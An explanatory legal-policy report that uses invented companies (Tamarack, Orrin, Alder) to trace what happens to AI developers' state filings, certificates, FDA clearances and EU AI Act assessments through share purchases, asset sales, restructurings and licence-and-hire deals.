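# Safety approvals and licences when an AI company changes hands

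## What approvals AI developers hold and how companies change hands

A safety approval is any licence, permit, certificate, clearance or required filing that lets an AI developer operate or attests to its safety practice. Approvals come from governments or private auditors. Each is based on facts about the developer at a particular time, such as who manages it and how it tests its models. But a company can change hands when investors buy it, a rival absorbs it, its founders reorganise it, or a larger firm hires away its staff and leaves the rest behind. Older licensing regimes, such as those for banking and nuclear power, have long had rules on what happens to an approval when its holder gets a new owner. Such rules for AI developers are few and recent.

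Tamarack is an invented developer that, in early 2027, trains large language models in New York, employs 400 people and holds three approvals. It has filed a disclosure statement with the state because its business and its largest model are big enough to make it a large frontier developer. (Recent US laws and bills define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.) An outside auditor has certified its AI management system, the procedures by which it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared one of its products, software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. A safety team of twelve decides whether each new model is fit for release.

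Then a bigger company, Orrin, buys it. The sale doesn't change the wording of the three documents, but Orrin's managers can now dissolve the safety team, move the model into another subsidiary or put a sales executive in charge of releases. How reliable the documents still are depends on what each one attaches to and on the legal form of the sale.

### Approvals by strength and by what they attach to

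Filings are the weakest kind of approval, because the developer sends information to an authority and can go ahead without the authority having to judge it. California and New York require identical transparency reports and identical frontier AI frameworks (a developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also requires developers to register and provide corporate information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Even so, from that date a large frontier developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

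A certificate means an outside body has examined the developer. The auditor compared Tamarack's procedures with a standard, most likely ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Such certification is usually voluntary, so a developer that loses its certificate may lose customers but can keep operating.

Public authorities issue permits, which allow a particular activity, such as testing driverless cars on public roads, under certain conditions. The FDA's clearance of the X-ray software has a similar legal effect. Tamarack obtained it through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), by showing that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

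A licence is stronger still, because the law bans an activity for everyone and an authority lifts the ban for one applicant after examining that applicant. No US law yet requires a general licence to build frontier AI, though members of Congress have proposed one. The closest example so far came in June 2026. According to a University of Surrey press release, the Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

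Statutes use words like "permit" and "licence" loosely, so one state's permit may be another's licence. It is safer to look at who examined the developer beforehand and what the developer must stop doing if it loses the approval.

An approval's strength matters throughout a company's operation, but when the company is sold, what the approval attaches to matters more. A company-attached approval belongs to a legal entity. Tamarack's certificate names Tamarack, so another firm cannot use it as its own. A product-attached approval covers a particular model, device or vehicle system, as the FDA's clearance covers the X-ray software. A person-attached approval covers a named individual in a particular role and ends when that person leaves the role. Tamarack has no person-attached approvals; the best-known examples are in banking, where regulators vet senior managers by name. New York's filing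 is a hybrid, since the company files it but must renew it when the model changes owners, under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

### How control moves

A change of control occurs when different people gain the power to direct a company. Buyers and founders can bring this about through several legal routes, and they tend to choose among them based on tax, liability and speed.

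In a share purchase, Orrin buys Tamarack's shares from their holders. Tamarack remains the same legal person with the same contracts, debts and employees, because the law treats a company as separate from its owners. Its approvals therefore continue unless a statute, a contract or the approval itself provides otherwise. Private contracts often restrict a change of control or make it depend on consent. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks*, a law firm's guide from June 2026, advises buyers to search for such clauses in customer contracts, data licences, cloud agreements, university arrangements and government grants. A hospital that supplied X-ray images for training may therefore be able to veto the purchase, even though the FDA cannot.

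In an asset purchase, Tamarack's shareholders keep the company, and Orrin buys its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data, X-ray software and some of its contracts. Because Orrin is a different legal person, it receives only the approvals whose terms allow a transfer. The certificate stays with Tamarack because the auditor examined Tamarack's organisation, not Orrin's. The clearance can transfer with the product. The FDA does not require a new 510(k) when ownership changes, according to FDAnews' *FDA Releases 510(k) Transfer Policy, Clarifies Area Previously in Shadow*, which reported on an earlier draft policy. The old owner removes the device from its entry in the agency's database, the new owner adds it, and if more than one company claims the same clearance, the agency contacts all of them. The FDA's later non-binding draft, *Transfer of a Premarket Notification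 (510(k)) Clearance* (2025), refers to the "transfer or sale" of a clearance from one holder to another.

If Tamarack and Orrin merge and Tamarack is the surviving company, its approvals still have the same holder. If Orrin absorbs Tamarack, corporate law usually transfers Tamarack's property and contracts to Orrin automatically, but an approval that names a single holder may not transfer, depending on its terms.

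A company can restructure internally without an outside buyer. Tamarack might put its medical software into a new subsidiary, create a holding company above itself or change its legal form. If the entity that holds an approval stays in place, so does the approval. If the model moves to a sister company, the move is legally a transfer between two legal persons, even if the same staff still work on it. A restructuring can also give a different board the final say over releases without moving any model or approval.

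The last type is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. (A technology licence is a private contract, not a licence from a regulator.) Suppose Orrin pays Tamarack for the right to use its models, and Tamarack's founders, safety team and most of its researchers resign to work at Orrin. Tamarack's shareholders still own a company with some cash, a few employees and all its approvals. Katten observes that buyers may want a team of researchers and engineers as much as any product, and this type of deal gets them the team without the rest of the company.

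For Tamarack the defaults come out as follows.

| Deal | State filing | Certificate | X-ray clearance | Who does the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Continues; needs renewal if the reported facts change materially | Continues, subject to the auditor's next review | Continues | The same team, under Orrin's orders |
| Asset purchase, or merger into Orrin | Orrin needs a current one for the model | Does not pass; Orrin needs its own audit | Can move with the product | Whomever Orrin hires or keeps |
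| Internal restructuring | Continues, unless the model moves to another entity | Continues for the entities that the audit covered | Continues, or moves with the product | Usually the same team, perhaps under a new superior |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Stays with Tamarack; Orrin files for itself | Stays with Tamarack | Stays with Tamarack | The same team, now at Orrin |

After a licence-and-hire deal, Tamarack still holds all three approvals but has almost nobody left to do the work behind them. The people who did that work are now at a company that acquired none of the approvals. In an asset purchase, Orrin may hire all twelve members of the safety team and copy their procedures word for word, but it still has to start its certification from scratch.

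These defaults have decent reasons behind them. Hospitals that run the X-ray software need it to remain lawful on the day after the sale, and re-examining a company at every trade in its shares would take up nearly all of an authority's time. The company is also likely to carry on as before if the buyer is a passive investor who leaves the managers alone. That is less likely if the buyer means to change how the company works, which is often the reason for buying an AI company. Katten's list of buyers' usual objectives includes specialist talent, proprietary data, computing capacity, distribution channels and foundation-model capabilities, and a buyer will find it hard to exploit most of these without changing the company.

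Deal contracts fill a little of this gap. Katten warns that a target may retrain its models or "alter safety guardrails" between signing and closing, and recommends that the contract expressly address such steps where they could affect the company's value or regulatory status. These clauses protect the buyer's purchase and apply only until closing, after which the buyer can alter the guardrails.

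### What merger control and investment screening cover

Governments review many of these deals. Under merger control, a competition authority asks whether a deal would weaken competition and so leave customers with higher prices, less choice or less innovation, not whether the new owner is competent to run the company. Katten reports that authorities in the US, the EU and the UK now study control of the main AI inputs (compute, data, models, talent and distribution) as well as overlaps between competitors. Such a review could well consider Tamarack's safety researchers, but as a scarce input that Orrin might keep from its rivals. A competition lawyer might argue that safety is one dimension of quality, and that a merger that lowers quality harms customers. This argument has some force where the merging companies compete with each other on safety, but much less against a buyer from another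 industry.

Investment screening is a separate review for risks to national security. In Britain, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister "call in" a deal for assessment when someone gains control of an entity or an asset. An acquirer gains control of an entity each time its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%. It also gains control when its votes are enough to pass or block resolutions, or when it can materially influence the entity's policy. An acquirer gains control of an asset when it can use the asset, or direct its use, to a greater extent than before. The Act's examples of assets include source code, algorithms and software.

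Buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before they cross one of the Act's share or voting thresholds in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. A deal completed without this approval is void, and Lee & Thompson's *Developing AI?*, a law firm's guide for creative-technology companies, puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The guide also says the government has five years to review such a deal, but the Act applies that limit only to deals that did not require notification. Whether or not notification was required, the minister has six months to act after learning of the deal.

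The minister has power over all of Tamarack's possible deals, provided that it does enough business in the UK, but the rules are stricter for some than for others. Orrin would have to notify the minister if it bought all of Tamarack's shares. It would not have to notify a purchase of assets, and the same would apply to a licence of Tamarack's models, because a right to use an asset can count as control of it. The Act barely covers the hiring half of a licence-and-hire deal, because its definition of an entity excludes individuals and its list of assets does not include employees. Internal reorganisations can currently need approval if they cross a threshold, but the government plans to exempt them as lower-risk, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The exemption makes sense if the concern is who ultimately owns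 the company, but less so if it is which board decides on releases.

The more serious limit is that the government can use the power only for national security. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), the government's statement of how it expects to use the power, rules out promoting "any other objectives". Officials weigh what the target does or could do, who the acquirer is, and how much control the acquirer gains. In one of the statement's examples, a UK investor buys 49% of an AI start-up. The start-up is high-risk because its technology could have military as well as civilian uses. The investor is probably low-risk, although a complex fund structure hides its ultimate owners. The government might call in the deal to study how someone could repurpose the technology, and might look further into the start-up's "security processes and governance structures".

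That last item comes close to a safety question. So does a passage on buyers with poor information security, whose purchase of a sensitive business may create a national security risk even if they are British. Orrin's purchase could therefore raise concern if thieves could easily copy model weights from its servers. If Orrin were instead British, well guarded, free of hostile ties and merely careless about testing, little in the statement would apply. A determined minister might still find grounds to intervene, since the Act leaves national security undefined and a careless owner could release a model that helps people to build weapons. But the statement contains no criteria for judging whether Orrin's release process is sound.

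Practice so far fits the narrow reading. The Cabinet Office reports that the government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026. It reviewed 1,220 and cleared 95.6% of those without further action. It made nine final orders, eight allowing the deal on conditions and one blocking it. Dan Spacie's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, finds three harms behind the government's interventions: disruption or dependency in critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and security capabilities, and transfers of capability that would help an adversary. The conditions address those harms. In 2025 the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacture and supply in the UK, and Lee & Thompson mention ring-fences around sensitive operations and limits on access to data. None of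 these conditions concerns how a company tests what it sells.

The AI category is also about to shrink. In March 2026 the UK government said in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) that it would refocus mandatory notification on companies that create or modify AI systems and drop most of those that only use them. In late September Spacie still described the changes as subject to secondary legislation. Tamarack, which trains its own models, would stay in the category.

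Orrin can therefore obtain every consent its purchase requires, and keep Tamarack's approvals, before any official has asked whether it is fit to run a frontier developer. Lawmakers have to decide whether the approvals should survive the sale or lapse until an official has asked that question. If the approvals survive, lawmakers must also choose whether to attach them to the company, its managers or its product, which can end up in different places after a deal. A harder question behind both decisions is whether a buyer can acquire safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice. It is not obvious that a buyer can, and safety culture can differ even between two teams on the same corridor.

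## New York's transfer rule and the other state frontier AI laws

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law determines what happens to the state filing when Orrin buys Tamarack. The section is part of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which a new office within the Department of Financial Services administers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. That left large developers about seven weeks to register before the Act takes effect.

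### What section 1428 requires

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, Tamarack must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model passes to a new owner or the information it last reported changes materially.

The statement gives the developer's names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts for officials, and a list of owners. If neither the developer nor its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are those who have the benefit of the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. If either company is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of 50% or more at the time of registration.

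The section does not let the office refuse a new owner. The office prescribes the form, can demand further information, publishes the names of developers that have filed, and charges each of them a share of its running costs. It has no power to approve a statement, and the section sets no test for buyers, so even a buyer with a long record of careless releases can satisfy the rule by filling in the form accurately.

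After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of costs. The daily charges for a year's delay would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million yearly revenue threshold for a large developer. The Act's general penalties are heavier, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, interprets them as also covering an unfiled disclosure statement. The wording supports this fairly well, since those penalties apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. But National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the daily charge as a distinct enforcement provision, and The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined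 to explain how the state would act against developers that fail to register.

The office could require more than the statute does. The 2026 amendment (New York State Senate text) lets it adopt rules "as needed" and consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore require notice before a sale closes, or a description of the buyer's plans for the safety team. A veto over buyers would be much harder to justify under this clause, because all of its examples concern information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* suggests that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, which makes a notice rule plausible.

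### A share purchase, a stock-market listing and a sale of weights

Suppose two founders own 45% and 15% of Tamarack, a venture fund owns 30%, and employees hold the other 10% in small lots. Tamarack is private, so its statement lists the founders and the fund. Orrin then buys every share. Tamarack still owns the model, so the sale triggers the duty to renew the statement only if it materially changes the reported information. The sale can safely be treated as doing so, because Davis Polk, a law firm, gives a change in ownership as its example of a material change. If Orrin is private, the new list shows Orrin, anyone who beneficially owns 5% of Tamarack through Orrin, and, for the next five years, the founders and the fund as former holders. If Orrin is publicly traded and has no majority shareholder, the list shows only Orrin.

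The section does not specify a number of days for the renewal. On a strict reading, the old statement stops being current at the moment of sale, so a careful buyer would have a new one ready to file on closing day. Even then, the office would learn of the purchase too late to influence it.

Control can also change hands without changing the list. If the fund buys 25 of the first founder's 45 percentage points, its stake rises from 30% to 55% and it can probably appoint Tamarack's board. The founder keeps 20%, so the same three names stay on the list. Section 1428 does not itself require Tamarack to report the size of each stake, but the office could add a column for it to its form.

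A stock-market listing raises the ownership threshold for disclosure to 50%, so a company may have fewer owners to name. Suppose Tamarack sells new shares to the public, equal to a fifth of the enlarged company. The founders now hold 36% and 12%, and the fund holds 24%. Nobody reaches 50%, so Tamarack's next statement includes no owners' names and no five-year history. Anthropic's stock-market listing would bring the same change of threshold. A reasonable defence of the rule is that officials can look up the names, because federal securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a US-listed company report their stakes publicly. But the listing also removes a trigger for renewal. If Orrin later buys the first founder's 36% and becomes the largest shareholder, the reported information stays the same and Tamarack need not renew until its two years are up. Under Britain's investment-screening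 law, the same purchase could need approval in advance.

Selling a model's weights transfers ownership of the model, so it triggers renewal. The sale may also count as a deployment. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and a buyer of weights is a third party. If it does count, and Tamarack had not yet released the model, Tamarack would have to publish a transparency report no later than the sale, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. An exception covers access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so Tamarack might not need to publish a report if the buyer planned to train the model further.

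### Training a model and owning one

Orrin needs its own disclosure statement for the weights only if it is a large frontier developer. This leaves a gap in the Act, because the definition covers only a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Suppose Orrin runs data centres, sells software and has never trained anything near the threshold of 10^26 operations. It now owns a frontier model and can sell access to it across New York, but as the definition is worded, Orrin is not a frontier developer because it did not train the model. It therefore needs no disclosure statement, safety framework or transparency report, and it has no duty under the Act to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone.

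The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly reads the law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host models developed by others from the definition of "frontier developer". The firm does not discuss outright purchases, but the definition does not mention ownership.

Tamarack, the seller, is in the opposite position. It is still a frontier developer after selling its only frontier model, because it trained that model and the definition has no end date. But its framework has to cover its own frontier models, and its incident reports have to cover incidents involving them, and it no longer has any.

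DIGIT could argue against this result. If Orrin had absorbed Tamarack in a merger instead of buying the weights, the office could say that Orrin had inherited Tamarack's duties along with its property. The Act's definition of a person also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so a buyer and seller who keep working closely together might count as one person that has trained the model. And the daily penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current filing, which is broader than "large frontier developer". But the penalty clause refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only of large frontier developers. The Act also does not define "large frontier model". A court might accept one of these arguments. A cautious buyer would probably file anyway, since filing is a small burden, but a buyer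 who wanted to avoid the Act would have a decent case.

Further training by the buyer makes it less clear whether the buyer is a frontier developer. Say Tamarack used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model and Orrin fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The Act counts both the original training run and later modifications towards the threshold, so the adapted model is certainly a frontier model. But a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and Orrin has used only a fiftieth of the threshold. The Act could be read as adding Tamarack's computation to Orrin's, which would make Orrin a frontier developer, or as counting only Orrin's own. National Law Review advises companies to assess fine-tuning and material modifications more closely, but doesn't settle the point. If Orrin starts to train a successor above the threshold, it becomes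 a frontier developer when that training begins.

A corporate group can create the same gap internally. If Tamarack moves its weights to a new sister company, the model has a new owner and Tamarack must renew its statement, but the sister company has never trained anything. Although the Act combines affiliates' revenue, it has no rule that combines their training.

New York had a rule that addressed much of this, but dropped it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, provided that if a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer". The recipient took on the Act's responsibilities whether or not it had ever trained a model.

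Lawyers disagree about who the clause covers. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* described it as applying to any person who made such a transfer. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* treated it as a limit on the exemption for academic research, which universities would lose if they passed their rights to commercial entities. The broader reading fits the words better, because the clause's subject is "a person", which the bill defined to include companies and partnerships, although the clause does come straight after the research exemption.

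Even on the broader reading, the clause was easy to avoid. If the seller kept a single right, such as permission to keep using the model internally, it would not have transferred everything, so the buyer would not have become the large developer. The clause would not have covered a licence-and-hire deal for the same reason.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole article with a new one that borrows definitions from California. The new text omits the transfer clause, which made a model's new owner responsible for it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the transfer clause was among the more specific provisions. It was most likely dropped along with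 the definitions around it. The amendment also added section 1428, which requires transfers of ownership to be reported.

The gap may be fairly narrow in practice. Many companies that can afford a frontier model train their own, and a large developer that buys another model must bring it within its existing framework. The gap matters more when the buyer is an investment firm, a data-centre operator or a defence contractor that wants one finished model and has no research programme. The gap could also reappear in federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft Great American AI Act largely follows the state definitions, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions are similar. Federal action might instead remove the state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets for a challenge under President Trump's executive order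 on state AI regulation.

### How a purchase can make a small developer large

The revenue test leads to a very different result for a buyer of shares. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its affiliates are the persons that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

Alder, a second hypothetical developer, has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $60 million in 2026. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not have to file a disclosure statement or publish a framework. The table shows its position in 2027 under four different owners.

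| Owner of Alder | Alder's 2026 revenue | Affiliates' 2026 revenue | Total | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its founders, who control no other company | $60m | $0 | $60m | No |
| A small rival | $60m | $300m | $360m | No |
| A fund controlling ten companies that earn $50m each | $60m | $500m | $560m | Yes |
| Orrin | $60m | $4,000m | $4,060m | Yes |

In the fund's case, none of the eleven companies comes near the threshold alone.

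If Orrin buys Alder on 15 March 2027, the most natural reading is that Alder becomes a large developer that day, because the definition has no grace period. Alder then needs a disclosure statement and a published framework that it follows in practice, and it must pay its share of the office's costs. It must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. National Law Review reports that the department wants these within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the first could be due on 30 April. Alder can also face the Attorney General's penalties, which apply only to large developers.

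Orrin's lawyers could argue that Alder would not become a large developer until 1 January 2028 at the earliest. The test concerns revenue that the developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year, and Orrin was not yet an affiliate in 2026, so Alder's total for that year would stay at $60 million. The office could settle the question by rule. It could also define control, since the Act sets no percentage and it is unclear whether a 30% stake would be enough.

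It makes sense for Alder to have more duties when new managers are arriving, but the Act imposes them based on a dollar total, not on what the buyer will change. If Orrin later sells Alder back to its founders, the total can fall to $60 million, and Alder may no longer need to keep a framework even though its model is just as capable.

The duties under the Act therefore depend more on the form of the deal than on its substance. If Orrin buys Alder's shares, all of the Act's duties apply to Alder and its model. But if Orrin buys only Alder's weights and has never trained a frontier model itself, it may have none of those duties.

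After a share purchase, the duties still fall on Alder and not on its parent, Orrin, unless Orrin is itself a frontier developer. The first print of the RAISE Act, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their corporate structure to limit liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The version that passed in June 2025 had no such provision, and neither does the amended Act. If the Attorney General sued a subsidiary with no money, recovering from its parent would depend on general company law, under which courts seldom make a parent pay.

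### Frameworks and audits after a sale

A published framework still applies after a share purchase, because Tamarack is still the company that must comply with it. Suppose the framework gives Tamarack's safety team the final word on releases. If Orrin's managers then overrule the team, Tamarack breaches its own framework and the Attorney General can seek penalties. But the managers can first rewrite the framework without anyone's consent, as long as Tamarack publishes any material modification, with a justification, within thirty days. Orrin could therefore take away the team's final word on closing day and tell the public almost a month later.

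How much a framework protects also depends on how specific it is. The Act requires it to describe "internal governance practices" in detail, but not to name a team or fix its size. If Tamarack's framework promised only review by suitably qualified staff, Orrin could dissolve the team of twelve without amending it. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a new body at Binghamton University, will help DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to Infobae. The reviewers would also need to ask about staff, because the framework would not show whether the people who carried it out had left.

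That matters most after a licence-and-hire deal. Tamarack still owns its model and has the same shareholders, so neither the transfer trigger nor the ownership list requires a new disclosure statement. The only reported facts likely to change are the names of the three contacts, if they have also left for Orrin, and Tamarack can replace them with any three people who remain. The framework is a more serious constraint, because Tamarack must keep complying with it and may no longer have the staff to do so. In that case, it would have to hire, withdraw its model or write a less demanding framework.

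When Tamarack sells its weights, its framework doesn't transfer with them. A buyer that is already a large frontier developer must apply its own framework to the model, which may differ considerably from Tamarack's. The buyer might not have to publish a new transparency report. The Act requires one for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and a model that Tamarack released last year and Orrin now sells unchanged under its own name is arguably neither.

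California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its publication rules match New York's, so a buyer has much the same freedom under it. Its definition of a frontier developer also begins with a person who has trained or initiated the training of a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows, so a buyer of finished weights can make the same argument in California. The main difference is that SB 53 has no disclosure statement, as Morrison Foerster point out, so Orrin's purchase would trigger no ownership filing. The responsible California agency also lacks the broad rulemaking power that New York gave its department, so California would find it harder to add a filing without new legislation.

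California's law protects whistleblowers employed by the companies it covers, a safeguard New York's Act lacks. After a share purchase, a Tamarack researcher who sees the new managers ignoring the framework keeps that protection. If the researcher moves with the weights to a buyer the law doesn't cover, they may lose it, though other employment laws might help.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. An audit gives outsiders better evidence than a company's own account, but a sale can make the audit outdated. If an auditor finishes work at Tamarack in February and Orrin takes over in March, the report describes the previous managers' practices. If audits are yearly, customers could rely on that report for eleven months before anyone examined the new managers' practices.

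The first print of New York's bill gives an idea of what such an audit might check. It would have made large developers hire a third party every year to assess their compliance and internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. Internal controls and senior staff are among the first things a new owner is likely to change. But a sale would not have made the next audit due sooner, and a company that had just become a large developer would have had ninety days before the requirement applied. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill.

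Audits also depend on the auditor's independence, which California's SB 813 addresses. A sale can damage that independence without any change at the audit firm. Suppose the firm that audits Tamarack earns a third of its income from consulting for Orrin. It has no obvious conflict of interest until Orrin buys Tamarack, when it becomes the auditor of a subsidiary of one of its largest clients. The conflict would be worse if Orrin bought the audit firm too. To catch either case, an authority would need to know who owns the developer and who owns the auditor, and SB 53 does not give California a list of developers' owners.

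## Certificates under the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

A company that buys finished model weights may fall outside New York's law because it never trained the model, but the EU AI Act is harder to avoid this way. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, and a company can become a provider by putting its name on someone else's product. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark.

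The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, which are regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others serve the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces or screening job applicants. The provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements and run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data and incident reports. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

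Suppose Orrin does not buy Tamarack until 2028, and by then Tamarack also sells a system in Europe that identifies people in recorded video.

### How a buyer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.25*, a compliance vendor's summary, adds a third case, in which the company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This would apply to Orrin if it bought a tool for sorting documents and sold it for ranking job applicants.

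Tamarack remains the provider after Orrin buys its shares, as long as the video system still carries Tamarack's name. If Orrin's marketing department puts Orrin's name on the system, Orrin becomes the provider, even if the same engineers in the same subsidiary still maintain it.

An asset purchase usually has the same result, because the buyer wants to sell under its own brand. The result is less clear if Orrin buys the Tamarack trademark together with the system and leaves the label unchanged, because Orrin then owns the name but has not put it on anything. A regulator would probably treat Orrin as the provider of the copies it sells from then on, since they would carry Orrin's trademark.

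A contract can also override the rule on names by allocating the duties differently. Tamarack could therefore sell the system and its engineers to Orrin while agreeing to remain responsible for the system. That would be odd, and hard to reconcile with Article 25(2), under which the original provider of a system stops being its provider once someone else becomes one.

Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then give its successor enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. It can now be fined for failing to do so. Few other rules for AI developers require a company to pass on what it knows about a product's faults. But the duty applies only when the provider changes, so a share purchase that leaves the system under its old label does not trigger it. The duty is also hard to fulfil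 after a licence-and-hire deal. If Tamarack's engineers have moved to Orrin and a security firm then substantially modifies the video system, Tamarack must explain the failure modes to that firm with almost nobody left who remembers them.

### Which events reopen an assessment

For most Annex III purposes, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and nobody issues a certificate, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The exception is biometric systems, whose provider needs a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. We assume that Tamarack has not fully applied them, so it needs a notified body.

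Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body makes two decisions. It approves Tamarack's quality management system, which is a judgement about the company. It also examines the video system's technical documentation and issues a certificate, which is a judgement about the product. But the certificate carries the provider's name and address, so the approval is not attached only to the product.

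| Rule | What triggers it | Does a new owner alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 (new provider) | A new name or trademark, a substantial modification, or a new purpose that makes the system high-risk | No |
| Article 43(4) (new assessment) | A substantial modification | No |
| Article 44 (expiry) | The end of the certificate's term | No |
| Annex VII, point 3.4 (changes to the company's procedures) | An intended change to the approved quality management system, or to the list of systems it covers | No, except for some small companies |
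| Annex VII, point 4.7 (changes to the product) | A change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose | No |

A substantial modification is a change to the system after its release that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. New shareholders do not change the system, but a new sales department might alter its intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose partly by the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements". If Orrin starts to recommend the video system in its brochures for judging shoppers' moods, it has changed the intended purpose even though the software is the same, and the system needs a new assessment.

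Orrin also inherits the exemption for changes that Tamarack planned in advance. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) requires no new assessment for changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. If Tamarack's file provided for the system to keep learning from new footage, it can continue to do so without a new assessment, even though different managers now choose the footage.

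Expiry is a slow safeguard because a certificate may remain valid for years after a company changes hands. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the notified body can extend them only after a reassessment. A four-year certificate issued in January 2028 could therefore run until January 2032, even if Orrin takes over in February 2028. The notified body must audit the company periodically until then, but Annex VII doesn't specify how often.

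Point 3.4, which matters most to Tamarack's safety team, requires the provider to tell the notified body about "any intended change" to the approved quality management system. The notified body examines the proposed change and decides whether the system still meets the Act's requirements or needs a reassessment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, those requirements include adequate staff and technical resources and clearly defined responsibilities for managers and staff. If the approved procedures give the team of twelve the final decision on releases, Orrin cannot simply delete that step on closing day and publish the change a month later, as it could with a framework in New York. The words "intended" and "proposed" suggest that Orrin must wait for the notified body's answer, although point 3.4 does not expressly forbid going ahead without it.

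The effect of a staffing change depends partly on how the procedures describe the work. If they give the final decision to "the head of safety", Orrin can replace the head of safety without changing the procedures. If all twelve members resign, nobody has intended a change, so point 3.4 may not apply. Tamarack would still be in breach, because point 3.3 requires it to keep implementing the approved system so that it remains adequate. But the notified body might not discover this until its next audit.

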